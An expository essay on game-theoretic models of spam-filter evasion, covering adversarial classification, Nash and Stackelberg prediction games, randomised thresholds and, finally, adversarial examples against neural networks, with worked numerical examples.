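# Game theory and attacks on spam filters: what equilibria tell a defender and what they assume about the attacker

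## The spam filter and the spammer as players in a game

A spam filter separates the email a person wants from the bulk mail that strangers send, mostly to sell something or to defraud. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what someone else decides. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) brought the two together by treating filtering as a contest between a classifier and a spammer who rewrites her messages to get past it. Researchers still work on models of this kind, as in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026). The practical question is whether someone who runs a mail server should follow the advice these models produce.

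### How a filter scores a message

The simplest learned filters use only the words in a message. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, recorded which words each message contained and counted how often each word appeared in mail that people had already sorted into junk and legitimate. A measured property, such as the presence of a word, is called a feature. Bayes' theorem then turns the counts into a probability that a new message is junk. The method is called naive Bayes because it treats the words within each class as independent of one another, although words in real messages are not.

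*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a version that is easy to follow by hand. Paul Graham took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and computed, for each word, the probability that a message containing it is spam. His filter scored new mail on the fifteen words whose probabilities were farthest from one half. In his mail, "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, and a message with both, and no other evidence, scored 99.97%. The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds, where 0.97 is about 32 to 1, 0.99 is 99 to 1, and multiplying them gives about 3,200 to 1. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each word adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the filter compares the total with a threshold.

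Innocent words also affect a message's score. A word with a spam probability of 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99, so it exactly cancels a word at 0.99. Graham found one spam message that had slipped through because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and "tcl", names of programming languages that were common in his ordinary mail. A spammer who knows which words have this effect can add them on purpose.

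Open-source filters in use compute the same sum. SpamAssassin's help page *Adjusting Rule Scores* describes a spam message that matched six tests, including one for exclamation marks in the subject line. It scored 1.3 points and passed a filter with a threshold of 9. *Configuration fundamentals*, from the documentation for the Rspamd filter, describes a word-based test that contributes at most 5.1 points to a total that includes many other tests. Rspamd can also add a neural network, but points and a threshold are enough for the models that follow.

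### Why blocking good mail costs more than missing spam

A filter can let spam in, which is a miss, or block a legitimate message, which is a false positive. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, called a miss a slight irritation and a false positive potentially critical, since the recipient may never learn that the message existed. He cited an executive of the filtering company BrightMail, who argued that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of filtering, because people must then go back to reading their spam folders. Graham added that people check the caught mail less as a filter improves, which makes each false positive more dangerous.

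The imbalance between the two errors determines the best threshold. Suppose a false positive does c times as much harm as a miss, and a message has probability p of being spam. The expected harm is (1 − p) × c from blocking it and p from passing it, so blocking does less harm only when p is greater than c/(c + 1). If c is 10, the cut-off is about 91%. Sahami and colleagues blocked only above 99.9%, which treats losing one legitimate message as being as bad as letting through 999 spam messages. Nobody knows the right ratio. Fawcett noted that researchers had tried 1, 10 and 100, and that only the person reading the mail could say what it should be.

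Providers handle this with caution and graded penalties. The SpamAssassin manual calls the default threshold of 5 "quite aggressive", suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider, and advises against automatically deleting marked mail. The settings in Rspamd's *Frequently Asked Questions* delay a message at 4 points, mark it as spam at 6 and reject it only at 15. Making a filter stricter therefore also harms people who have nothing to do with spam.

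### Why the past stops resembling the future

A filter trained on old mail works if new mail resembles the old. Some changes in spam have nothing to do with filters. Fawcett recounted that in April 2003 spammers flooded the internet with advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". Soon afterwards, the words peculiar to that campaign were almost useless for identifying spam. Retraining on new mail can correct for this kind of change, though somewhat late.

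Spammers also change their mail because of the filter. They wrote "v.ia.g.ra", broke up words with invisible formatting code, and padded messages with common English words. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that methods for ordinary drift let the source of the data change over time, but not in response to the classifier. When the source does respond, a filter's accuracy on last month's mail reflects its performance against spammers who were responding to a different filter. Changing an input after training so that the filter misclassifies it is called evasion. Tampering with the mail the filter learns from is a separate kind of attack.

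### A game small enough to solve by hand

In game theory, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that scores every combination of actions for each player. Here the players are the learner, who chooses the filter, and the attacker, who changes spam so that the filter lets it through. Each player has a cost function, which measures how bad an outcome is for that player. The attacker's cost function includes a penalty for altering the message. A player's best response is the action that minimizes that player's cost, given the other player's action.

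If a spam message scores 3 points above the filter's threshold, the spammer can add harmless words to get it delivered. Each word lowers the score by 1 point and her payoff by 1, while delivery raises her payoff by 5. Three words bring the message down to the threshold, so it is delivered and her net payoff is 2. If the learner makes the filter 3 points stricter, she needs six words, which would lower her payoff by more than delivery would raise it, so she gives up. But the stricter filter also blocks legitimate messages that scored just under the old threshold.

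Comparing these outcomes also requires a numerical loss for each kind of error. Suppose the learner loses 1 for each point of tightening, because it blocks legitimate mail, and 4 if the spam gets through.

| Points of tightening | Words she needs | Her gain, delivery worth 5 | Learner's cost | Her gain, delivery worth 10 | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 (a tie) | 2 or 6 | 5 | 6 |
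| 3 | 6 | −1, gives up | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 11 | −6, gives up | 8 | −1, gives up | 8 |

If delivery is worth 5 to the spammer, the learner should tighten the filter by 3 points. If delivery is worth 10, tightening by 3 points blocks good mail and stops no spam, and driving the spammer out would take 8 points. The learner then does best to leave the filter alone. But if the harm from delivered spam rises from 4 to 9, tightening by 8 points becomes the better choice. The filter and the message are the same in all three cases, but the best adjustment is 3, 0 or 8 points depending on values that the learner has to guess.

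### Three ways to solve it

The table assumes that the learner commits to a filter first and the spammer sees it before she replies. The solution of such a game is a Stackelberg equilibrium: the learner works out the spammer's best response to every possible filter, then picks the filter that leaves it best off. At 2 points of tightening there is a tie, because the spammer breaks even whether she sends or not, and the learner's loss is either 2 or 6 depending on her choice. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) cautiously assumes that ties go against the learner, so in this example the learner chooses 3 points of tightening instead of 2.

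Now both players choose without seeing the other's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions, each a best response to the other. If the spammer starts with three words, the learner's best response is to tighten the filter to 1. The spammer then does best by adding a fourth word, and the learner responds by tightening to 2. A fifth word would only let her break even, and if she tries it, the learner tightens to 3 and she gives up. The learner then has no reason to stay strict and relaxes to 0, where three words work again. The cycle repeats, so no pair of fixed settings is an equilibrium.

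The players can still randomise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the general result, which John Nash proved in 1950, that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium if players may choose their actions by chance. Here the learner leaves the filter alone 60% of the time and tightens it by 1 or by 2 points 20% of the time each. Three words then succeed 60% of the time, which gives the spammer an average return of 3, exactly offsetting the 3 she gives up to add them. Four or five words also break even. The spammer can stay out half the time and use three words or four a quarter of the time each, which gives the learner an average loss of 2 whichever of its three settings it uses. The learner's percentages depend entirely on the spammer's figures (3 divided by 5 gives the 60%), so a learner that misjudges her prize gets its own percentages wrong.

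A learner who doesn't know what the attacker wants may prefer minimax, which means choosing the filter whose worst case is least bad, as if the attacker cared only about doing harm. Such an attacker will add any number of words, whatever the expense, so tightening the filter never stops her, and the learner leaves it at 0 and loses 4. Against the spammer with a prize of 5, the learner could have lost only 3. Minimax fits zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) defends something close to this assumption for fraud, where the money the thief gains is money the defender loses. The assumption fits spam less well, because a spammer wants buyers and gains nothing when a provider blocks somebody else's message. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021)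 points out that people who manipulate data often do so only for their own benefit, and *Strategic Classification* (2015) gives the example of a good student entering a good college, which benefits both sides.

### What each player has to know

All of these solutions used both players' figures. Under complete information, both players know both cost functions and all the available actions. Common knowledge is a stronger condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates it with students who have each heard privately that their teacher will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. When one of them announces the news aloud, everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

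How much the players must know about each other depends on the length of the spam game. If the learner commits to a filter first and the spammer replies once, she needs only to see the filter and know her own costs, while the learner has to know those costs and trust her to act on them. The requirement grows quickly with more moves, and an arms race between filters and spammers has a great many. In a four-move game that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through, the first player must already reason about what the other knows about what he knows.

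Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows all the other's parameters. They conceded that this is unlikely in practice, but thought rough guesses plausible. A Bayesian game relaxes the assumption by giving a player only a probability distribution over what the other wants or knows. For example, the learner above might assign equal probability to a prize of 5 and a prize of 10. It would then have to choose one filter for both possible spammers, and it would still need a basis for those probabilities.

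### The four assumptions

Every model of this kind has to fill in four blanks about the attacker:

1. What she wants. The prize of 5 or 10 goes here, and so does the choice between a spammer after profit and one who only means harm.
2. What changes cost her. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, stress that altered malware must still run, and that some features are much easier to alter than others. Altered spam must still sell. Graham expected filters to push spammers towards bland notes with a link, which would draw fewer buyers, so the true cost of a change may be lost sales, which are harder to count than added words.
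3. What she knows of the filter. She may know every word's score, or only whether her last batch arrived. Graham wanted each user to have a filter trained on his or her own mail, partly because spammers could not then tune a message to pass all of them.
4. Who moves first. Published games have the learner first, the attacker first, or both at once.

The last two are linked, since moving second helps the attacker only if she can see what the learner did. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers* therefore uses a Nash equilibrium where the attacker cannot observe the defence perfectly. The Stackelberg prediction game, which Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer introduced in 2011, instead assumes that the attacker knows the learner's model fully and that the learner knows the attacker's costs and possible actions perfectly, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). The first three blanks are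 familiar outside game theory. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by, among other things, the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

### What would count as useful guidance

A game-theoretic filter is optimal by construction against the attacker in its model, but some real spammers will be lazy, misinformed or pursuing a different goal from the one modelled. Dalvi and colleagues wrote that when the opponent does not play optimally, "standard game theory gives no guidance on how to play". A useful test is whether the filter does better than an ordinary filter retrained on fresh spam when both face attackers that nobody designed to fit the model. For a fair comparison, the two should block equal amounts of legitimate mail, because almost any filter can catch more spam by blocking more legitimate mail.

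A theorem establishes what follows from the four assumptions, for instance that an equilibrium exists or that there is only one. It does not establish whether any spammer satisfies them, so this test does not apply to it. A theorem is useful to a defender because it makes the conditions explicit enough to check.

Experiments on stored mail use real messages, but they cannot show how spammers would react to a new filter. Researchers can train on earlier mail and test on later mail, as Sahami and colleagues did, but the later spam was still written with other filters in mind. They can also simulate the spammer's reaction, but if the simulated spammer has the same costs and knowledge that the filter was designed for, the filter is almost certain to win. Attacking the filter in ways its designers did not plan for is much more informative, although the result covers only the attacks that the researchers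 thought to try.

In an experiment with human subjects, the experimenter can set the prize and the cost of each change and watch whether people find the best response or settle for something cruder. But those people may not behave like someone who sends millions of messages for a living. When a prediction fails, it is also hard to tell why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the fault may lie in the theory, in the game chosen to represent the situation, or in the story connecting the two. A defender has less need to know which, because a filter lets spam through whether it was built on the wrong costs or on the wrong theory of choice.

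Only records of real spammers and working filters can supply the actual rewards, costs and habits. These records have no control group, so if spam falls after a provider changes its filter, the spammers may have given up, moved to another provider's customers, or ended a campaign. To tell these explanations apart, the provider would have to run two filters side by side on comparable mailboxes, and even then a spammer who noticed the difference could shift her effort to the weaker filter.

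## What theorems say about the equilibrium filter

The game in the previous section had one spam message and a handful of settings, so a table was enough to solve it. A real filter weighs thousands of words, and a spammer can alter any of them. To solve a game of that size, researchers have to write both players' losses as formulas, prove that a solution exists and find a way to compute it. The formulas fill in the four blanks about the attacker, so a defender can tell from them which kind of spammer each filter suits.

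### One reply from each side

Dalvi and colleagues describe each player by a utility, which is a cost with the sign reversed, so that more is better. In the version they used for spam, the learner earns 1 for a correct decision, loses 1 for a miss and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for a false positive. It may also have to pay for measuring a feature. That matters in counter-terrorism, where a measurement can occupy a team of people, and hardly at all in email. The learner's utility is an average over all mail:

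U(learner) = Σ P(x, y) × [value of the decision C(A(x)) when the truth is y − cost of measuring features]

Here x is a message, y is its true class, P(x, y) is how often that combination occurs, A(x) is the message after the spammer has altered it, and C is the filter's decision. The spammer's utility has the same form:

U(spammer) = Σ P(x, y) × [value to her of the decision C(A(x)) when the truth is y − W(x, A(x))]

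The spammer can alter spam but not legitimate mail. She gains from delivered spam and loses W for the alterations. One version of W is 1 for each added word, another is proportional to the number of characters added, and a third is 1 for each word replaced with a synonym.

The learner first trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter as if there were no spammer, and the learner's utilities determine the threshold. A spam message's gap is the number of points by which its score exceeds the threshold, and the spammer has to close that gap to get the message through.

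Every change open to her has a price and a gain, which is the number of points it takes off the score. She solves this problem:

minimise the total price of the changes, subject to total gain ≥ gap, with at most one change to each feature.

The spammer either makes each change or does not, so each unknown is 0 or 1 and the problem is an integer linear program. Suppose she needs to lower the score by 6 points. One change lowers it by 5 at a cost of 3, and two others lower it by 3 each at a cost of 2 each. The 5-point change gives the most points per unit of cost, but it leaves her 1 point short, and adding a second change raises the total cost to 5. The two smaller changes together are enough, at a total cost of 4. With thousands of words there are far too many combinations to try, and the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Dalvi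 and colleagues therefore round scores to whole units. Their program works through the features one at a time and keeps a table of the lowest cost for each possible reduction in score. If every added word costs the same, she doesn't need this method and can start with the words that lower the score most.

The attacker makes the changes needed to get a message past the filter if they cost less than delivery is worth to her. If they cost more, she sends the message as it is.

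### What the filter does about the disguise

The learner can now predict what disguised spam looks like. Of all the probabilities in the naive Bayes calculation, the spammer's behaviour alters only one, the probability that a spam message arrives in the form x′. The corrected value has two parts:

new P(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every message x that she would disguise as x′, plus the old P(x′ | spam) if she would send x′ unaltered.

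Suppose, as an invented example, that a certain advertisement makes up 1 in 1,000 spam messages, and its cheapest disguise adds the words "syllabus" and "attached". Messages with exactly this disguised text used to make up 1 in 100,000 spam messages and 1 in 20,000 legitimate ones. If half of all mail is spam, the odds that such a message was spam were 1 to 5, so the old filter passed it. The corrected probability of the message among spam is 1 in 1,000 plus 1 in 100,000, which raises the odds to about 20 to 1, so the new filter blocks it.

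Summing over every message that could be disguised as x′ would take too long, but Dalvi and colleagues proved a result that gives a shortcut. If x′ is the lowest-cost disguise of some message, it is also the lowest-cost disguise of any version of that message with some of the changes already made. The program can therefore undo one change to x′ at a time and check which changes lead back to spam that the spammer would have disguised as x′. Counting only the messages found through these single changes gives a lower bound on the sum, which worked well enough in their tests.

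More strangely, the second part of the formula makes the new filter deliver the original advertisement if it arrives undisguised. The spammer could have disguised it at a profit, so a spammer who plays optimally would never send it like this, and its corrected probability of coming from a spammer is zero. Dalvi and colleagues note that some legitimate messages that naive Bayes used to block now get through, because a real spammer would have hidden better. But the same rule also delivers crude spam from anyone who hasn't adapted, which the old filter would have caught.

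The model rests on five numbered assumptions:

1. Both players know all the prices and utilities, and the naive Bayes model with all its word probabilities.
2. The spammer believes that the learner is unaware of her, so she attacks the plain naive Bayes filter.
3. The learner assumes that she always chooses the cheapest disguise, and only when it pays.
4. She has not tampered with the training mail.
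5. Every real change costs something, and changing a feature in two steps never costs less than changing it in one.

The fifth is harmless for most price lists, and the proof of the shortcut needs it. The first two are hard to reconcile, because the spammer knows every parameter of the filter but is wrong about which filter she faces, and the learner is always exactly one step ahead of her.

### Why they stopped short of an equilibrium

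The spammer chooses a best response to the old filter, the learner chooses a best response to her disguise, and the model stops there. The result is not an equilibrium, because the spammer would want to change her disguise again if she learned of the new filter.

Dalvi and colleagues stated one theorem about equilibria but omitted the proof for lack of space. If every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, a Nash equilibrium always exists, and a computer can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. They gave three reasons for not using it. First, the calculation needs the exact probability of every possible message, which neither player has. Second, there are too many possible filters. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 messages, and a filter may block or pass each of them, which makes 2 to the power of 1,024 filters, a number with 309 digits. Third, an equilibrium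 strategy assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they called highly unrealistic here, and they remarked that game theory gives no guidance when the opponent doesn't.

The last objection also applies to their own filter, since the third assumption requires the attacker to play optimally. But she only has to find the best disguise against a filter she knows, without working out what the learner expects her to do. In their simulation, the two sides kept responding to each other, and the attacker could only add words. Play never settled, because overused words became suspicious, spammers dropped them, and the words then looked innocent again.

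### The Nash prediction game

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, computed an equilibrium. They made the game manageable by allowing only linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature, as naive Bayes does. A message with features x gets the score w·x, where w is the list of weights, and a positive score means spam. The learner chooses w. The other player, who represents all senders, honest or not, chooses how to change each of the n training messages from xᵢ to x′ᵢ. These changes stand in for what senders will do to future mail.

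In the version they call Nash logistic regression, the two costs are:

learner's cost = Σ cᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·x′ᵢ)) + ρ_L × ½‖w‖²

attacker's cost = Σ dᵢ log(1 + exp(w·x′ᵢ)) + ρ_A × (1/n) Σ ½‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The label yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The learner's logarithm is large when a message scores on the wrong side of zero, and the attacker's is large when a message gets a high spam score, whether or not it is spam. The numbers cᵢ and dᵢ measure how much each message matters to each player, and each set adds up to 1. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Penalising it, which is called regularisation, stops the filter from relying too heavily on a few words that happened to separate the training mail. The attacker's penalty grows with the distance between the original message and the altered one, and ρ_A controls how fast it grows, so she changes little when ρ_A is high.

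Playing the equilibrium is rational, according to Brückner and colleagues, only if four conditions hold:

1. Both players act at the same time.
2. Both know both cost functions and all the available actions.
3. Both act so as to secure their own lowest cost.
4. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

The fourth, uniqueness, matters because a learner that plays its part of one equilibrium against an attacker who plays her part of another may do arbitrarily badly. Similarly, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but drivers who follow different rules can collide. Uniqueness doesn't explain how the players reach the equilibrium, though. Brückner (2012) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games*, that the concept of a Nash equilibrium leaves that process aside.

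### When there is exactly one equilibrium

This game always has at least one equilibrium in fixed choices, whereas the players in the small spam game had to randomise. This is because the spammer's payoff in the small game jumped at the threshold, while the logarithmic costs above change gradually and curve upwards like a bowl. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that the natural measure, which counts a message as either blocked or delivered, does not meet the conditions of their proof, so they approximate it with the logarithm. Under this approximation, the spammer keeps gaining, though less and less, by pushing a message further below the threshold, but a real spammer would stop once it was delivered. The proof also requires continuous actions, so the spammer may add a tenth of a word. The researchers expect this extra freedom to make the filter more defensive than it should be, but less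 so than a worst-case filter.

Uniqueness takes more. The two players' loss functions must have the same curvature at every score, which Brückner and colleagues call "a crucial restriction", and which the pair of logarithms satisfies. Either both players must weigh each message equally, or the price of altering one message must not depend on how she alters the others, and the squared distance above satisfies that too. The remaining condition is about size:

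ρ_L × ρ_A ≥ n × Σ cᵢdᵢ

If every message counts equally, each cᵢ and dᵢ is 1/n. The sum is then n × 1/n² = 1/n, and the right-hand side is 1, so it is enough that the product of the two regularisation parameters is at least 1. The learner needs a ρ_L of only 0.125 if the attacker's penalty for altering mail is high, say ρ_A = 8, but needs 10 if the penalty is low, say ρ_A = 0.1.

The proof compares the effects of the players' penalties and losses. The penalties pull the learner towards small weights and the attacker towards unaltered mail, while the losses make each player's best choice depend on what the other does. When the penalties are strong enough, this dependence is too weak to allow a second equilibrium. The dependence is strongest for legitimate mail, where the bound on the combined slope of the two losses is twice as large as for spam. This makes sense because an honest sender and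 a filter both want a low score, and people who want the same thing can often settle on more than one convention. The condition on the penalties guarantees a single equilibrium but may not be necessary for one. When Brückner and colleagues violated it by a factor of up to 4 on real mail, every run of their algorithm still reached the same equilibrium. With larger violations, some runs reached different equilibria or none.

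The learner can choose ρ_L, but ρ_A is supposed to describe real spammers. A provider can always make the product large enough by assuming a large enough ρ_A. The theorem then guarantees that the assumed game has one equilibrium, whether or not that game matches how spammers behave.

### The proof that failed

In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer's *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* claimed to prove uniqueness under weaker conditions. The theorem required convex, smooth losses that moved in opposite directions as the score rose, and strictly convex penalties of any strength. It set no condition on the product of the parameters. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at Würzburg, found a flaw in the proof and then helped write the 2012 paper that replaced it.

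The 2009 proof concerned a matrix that records how each player's marginal cost responds to small moves by either player. The equilibrium is unique if this matrix is positive definite, meaning that multiplying it by any nonzero vector z on both sides gives a positive number. The proof split the matrix into a sum and checked that none of the parts' eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors) were negative. That check is enough for a symmetric matrix, but it can mislead when the matrix is not symmetric, as is generally the case here. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, but z = (1, −1) gives 1 − 4 + 1 = −2. A sum can also have a negative eigenvalue when its parts have none. Adding the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1), whose eigenvalues are also both 1, gives a matrix with rows (2, 4) and (4, 2) and eigenvalues 6 and −2.

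Brückner and colleagues wrote that they had "unproven" the earlier claim. This did not refute the claim, because they did not exhibit a game that met the 2009 conditions and had two equilibria. But for three years, anyone who trained a weakly regularised filter of this kind could cite a guarantee that nobody had proved. The repaired theorem guarantees less, and its extra conditions make the learner's choice depend on a number that describes the attacker.

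The 2009 paper also listed several "catches" of the Nash equilibrium. One is that an adversary may accept a worse outcome for herself to hurt the learner, in which case the equilibrium filter may do worse than a minimax filter.

### The attacker who sees the filter

Two years later, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) argued against their earlier solution. A spammer can send test messages and see which arrive, so she may know a good deal about the filter before she writes her next campaign. If she does, or if she departs from the equilibrium for any other reason, they write that a learner may be "ill-advised to play the Nash equilibrium". Their Stackelberg version keeps the same costs but lets the attacker see w before she responds. The learner no longer needs a unique Nash equilibrium, or an attacker who can calculate one, but it still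 has to know her costs.

With w fixed, her reply takes a few lines of calculus. For each message she chooses x′ to minimise

d × ℓ(w·x′) + (ρ_A/n) × ½‖x′ − x‖²

where ℓ is her loss from a given score. At the minimum the slope is zero in every direction:

d × ℓ′(w·x′) × w + (ρ_A/n) × (x′ − x) = 0

Rearranging gives

x′ = x − (n × d/ρ_A) × ℓ′(w·x′) × w

So the attacker moves the message only along the weight vector, because moving perpendicular to it would add distance without changing the score. Suppose the filter gives "free" a weight of 2 and "meeting" a weight of −1, every message counts equally, ℓ′ is 1 and ρ_A is 10. She then subtracts a tenth of (2, −1) from the message, reducing "free" by 0.2 and increasing "meeting" by 0.1. If the message originally contained "free" once and did not contain "meeting", its score falls from 2 to 1.5.

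The proof assumes that the attacker can reach every point in the space of features, but nobody can write 0.8 of a word. The squared distance does give her exactly one best reply, so the ties that complicated the small game don't occur. It also reduces her optimisation to one unknown per message, the length of the shift. Without such a shortcut, problems with one optimisation nested inside another are NP-hard even when all the formulas are linear. The reduced problem is still not convex in general, and the standard solvers that Brückner and Scheffer used find only a local optimum, which may not be the best filter.

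### A wider margin for spam

The simplest case is an attacker whose loss is the score itself, so that every point off the score is worth the same to her. Then ℓ′ is 1 everywhere. If every message counts equally, every score falls by the same amount, κ (kappa):

κ = ‖w‖²/ρ_A

In the example ‖w‖² is 2² + 1² = 5, and κ is 5/10, or 0.5, which matches the drop from 2 to 1.5.

Now let the learner be a support vector machine. This is a linear classifier that wants more than the right sign. It asks every spam message to score at least 1 and every legitimate message to score at most −1, pays a penalty for each shortfall, and keeps the weights small. The distance it demands from zero is the margin. In the game, the learner makes this demand of the scores after the attacker's move:

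- spam: w·x − κ ≥ 1, so the original message must score at least 1 + κ
- legitimate mail: w·x − κ ≤ −1, so the original message must score at most −(1 − κ)

The margin is 1 + κ for spam and 1 − κ for other mail. With κ at 0.5, training spam has to score at least 1.5, while legitimate mail only has to score −0.5 or lower. If altering mail becomes prohibitively difficult, κ shrinks to zero and the filter becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

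Brückner and Scheffer point out that this classifier already existed as the support vector machine with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor described in a 2003 paper on sorting Chinese documents. Any κ that a user of their method might pick gives the same filter as some attacker in the game, and vice versa. The worst-case version of the game, in which the attacker's loss is the negative of the learner's, also reproduces an existing classifier if the learner uses the usual support vector loss. A third version, in which the attacker has the logarithmic loss from the Nash game, did not match an existing method.

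With equal weights, the margin for legitimate mail narrows because the single player who stands for all senders moves legitimate mail as well as spam by κ. If honest senders changed nothing, their κ would be zero and their margin would stay at 1. This differs slightly from the reasoning of Brückner and Scheffer, who found the uneven margins intuitive because spam varies a great deal and legitimate mail hardly changes. The logarithmic loss comes closer to their intuition, because its slope shrinks as the score falls, so a message that already looks innocent hardly moves.

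The linear case simplifies further for a standard support vector machine, which adds a constant b to every score and chooses it freely. The altered score is then w·x + b − κ. The learner can raise b by κ and cancel the attacker's move completely, after which the training problem is the same as if she did not exist. The weights come out exactly as in ordinary training, and the only difference is that every new message scores κ points higher. A provider would get the same filter by training the usual way and lowering the threshold by κ. (The filters in the 2011 paper have no free constant, so there the uneven margins affect the weights too.)

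### A threshold that varies at random

All these filters always treat a given message the same way. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender randomise and use classifiers of any form. An agent is an attacker with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise. Ordinary users behave according to a distribution that both players know. An attacker chooses an attack v, receives a reward R(v), and loses a fixed amount c if the defender detects her. The defender loses what the attacker gains and also incurs a loss from false alarms.

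The number of possible classifiers is again enormous, at about a million (2^20) for 20 possible attacks. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender can ignore nearly all of them without doing any worse. It only needs to consider the 21 classifiers that flag every behaviour whose gain to the attacker is above some threshold. In most cases it should draw the threshold at random, because an attacker who knew a fixed threshold would stay just below it.

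The probabilities follow from making the attacker indifferent between attacks. If one attack earns her 1 more than another and she loses 10 when detected, the defender has to detect the bigger attack 10 percentage points more often, or she would always choose it. Each threshold inside the range gets a probability equal to the step in reward at that point divided by c, the attacker's loss from detection. In one example, the rewards run from 0 to 100 in steps of 1 and the loss is 120, so each of these thresholds gets a probability of 1/120. The attacker also has to keep the defender indifferent. She does this by copying how often ordinary users show each of the more rewarding kinds of behaviour, scaling those frequencies up so that, for each kind, the defender's gain from catching her equals the loss from false alarms.

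This result partly answers the complaint of Dalvi and colleagues about opponents who play badly. The false-alarm cost does not depend on what the attacker does, so adding it to her payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing her choices. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium mix is also the minimax choice, so the defender gets at least its equilibrium payoff on average, no matter how she attacks. The guarantee still takes the rewards and the cost of detection as given.

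A larger obstacle for a mail provider is that the attacker in this model keeps her reward even when the defender detects her. This assumption fits fake news, which spreads before anyone labels it, or a malicious app, which earns money until the store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues say that the model doesn't cover ordinary spam filtering, because nobody sees a message that the filter has marked as spam, so the spammer gets nothing.

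### The advice in plain words

Dalvi and colleagues advise treating an innocent-looking message as spam if a few easy edits would turn it back into a common spam message. A provider could get most of this benefit without game theory by disguising known spam in the easiest ways and adding the copies to the training mail, though the model does offer a principled way to decide which disguises to expect. They also advise delivering spam that its sender could have disguised but didn't. A provider should ignore that advice, because it rests only on the assumption that spammers play optimally.

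According to the Nash prediction game, a defender should train on mail as senders would alter it, and rely less on particular words the more easily senders can alter the mail. Brückner and colleagues observe that the second recommendation is intuitive, because a filter that closely fits its training mail will do badly if that mail is a poor guide to future mail. The game adds a specific prediction of the altered mail, but this prediction is only as good as the value used for ρ_A, which no theorem provides.

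In the Stackelberg game with a linear attacker, the defender should require a higher score from spam in training, or simply make the threshold stricter. The game was plainly not needed to find this classifier, which was already eight years old and came from a problem with no attacker. A provider could treat κ as an ordinary setting and adjust it on recent mail. The derivation gives a reason for the setting and a rough rule for its size, which should grow with the squared weights and shrink as altering mail gets harder for the attacker. It also shows that this attacker changes little, because she lowers every score by the same amount and the filter therefore needs the same correction for every message.

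A defender who only studied past mail, however, would never think of randomising the threshold, because against any fixed collection of messages some single threshold does at least as well as every random mixture. Randomising helps only when somebody is watching the filter and choosing a reply, which takes a game to represent. The proof by Dritsoula and colleagues does not cover ordinary spam, but the small game in the previous section, where the spammer earned nothing from blocked mail, also ended with the learner randomising.

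## What theorems say about neural-network classifiers

In the early 2010s researchers found that changes too small for a person to see could make a neural network, a classifier with many layers of adjustable weights, mislabel a photograph. As *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) points out, the problem was already familiar from spam filtering. The theory that followed kept the two players but dropped the attacker's price list. She may now move each input x by any amount up to a fixed distance ε (epsilon), her budget, and pays nothing for it. She wants as many errors as possible, so the game is zero-sum, and the learner looks for the minimax classifier:

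minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of [the largest error(θ, x + η, y) with ‖η‖ ≤ ε]

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the true class, η is the attacker's change, and the error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, so the attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

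Adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues put into its standard form in 2018, approximates the minimax choice by alternating two steps. It searches for the most harmful permitted change to each training image, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly.

### Why no fixed classifier is safe

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, asked whether this game has an equilibrium when neither player randomises. It can have a trivial one, for example when the two classes are bell curves on a line with the boundary midway between them. The attacker pushes every point as far towards the boundary as she can, and the best boundary is still midway. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, although the learner has done nothing to limit the damage.

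This equilibrium needs an attacker who moves points for no reason, including points that cannot reach the boundary. Pinot and colleagues therefore added a small penalty, either for each point she moves or for the distance she moves it. They proved that no pair of fixed choices is then an equilibrium, however small the penalty. The attacker now moves only the points that she can get across the boundary, so the strip just beyond it fills with points from the other class, while its own points leave. The learner's best response is to relabel the strip. The learner then labels the moved points correctly, so the attacker has to change her attack.

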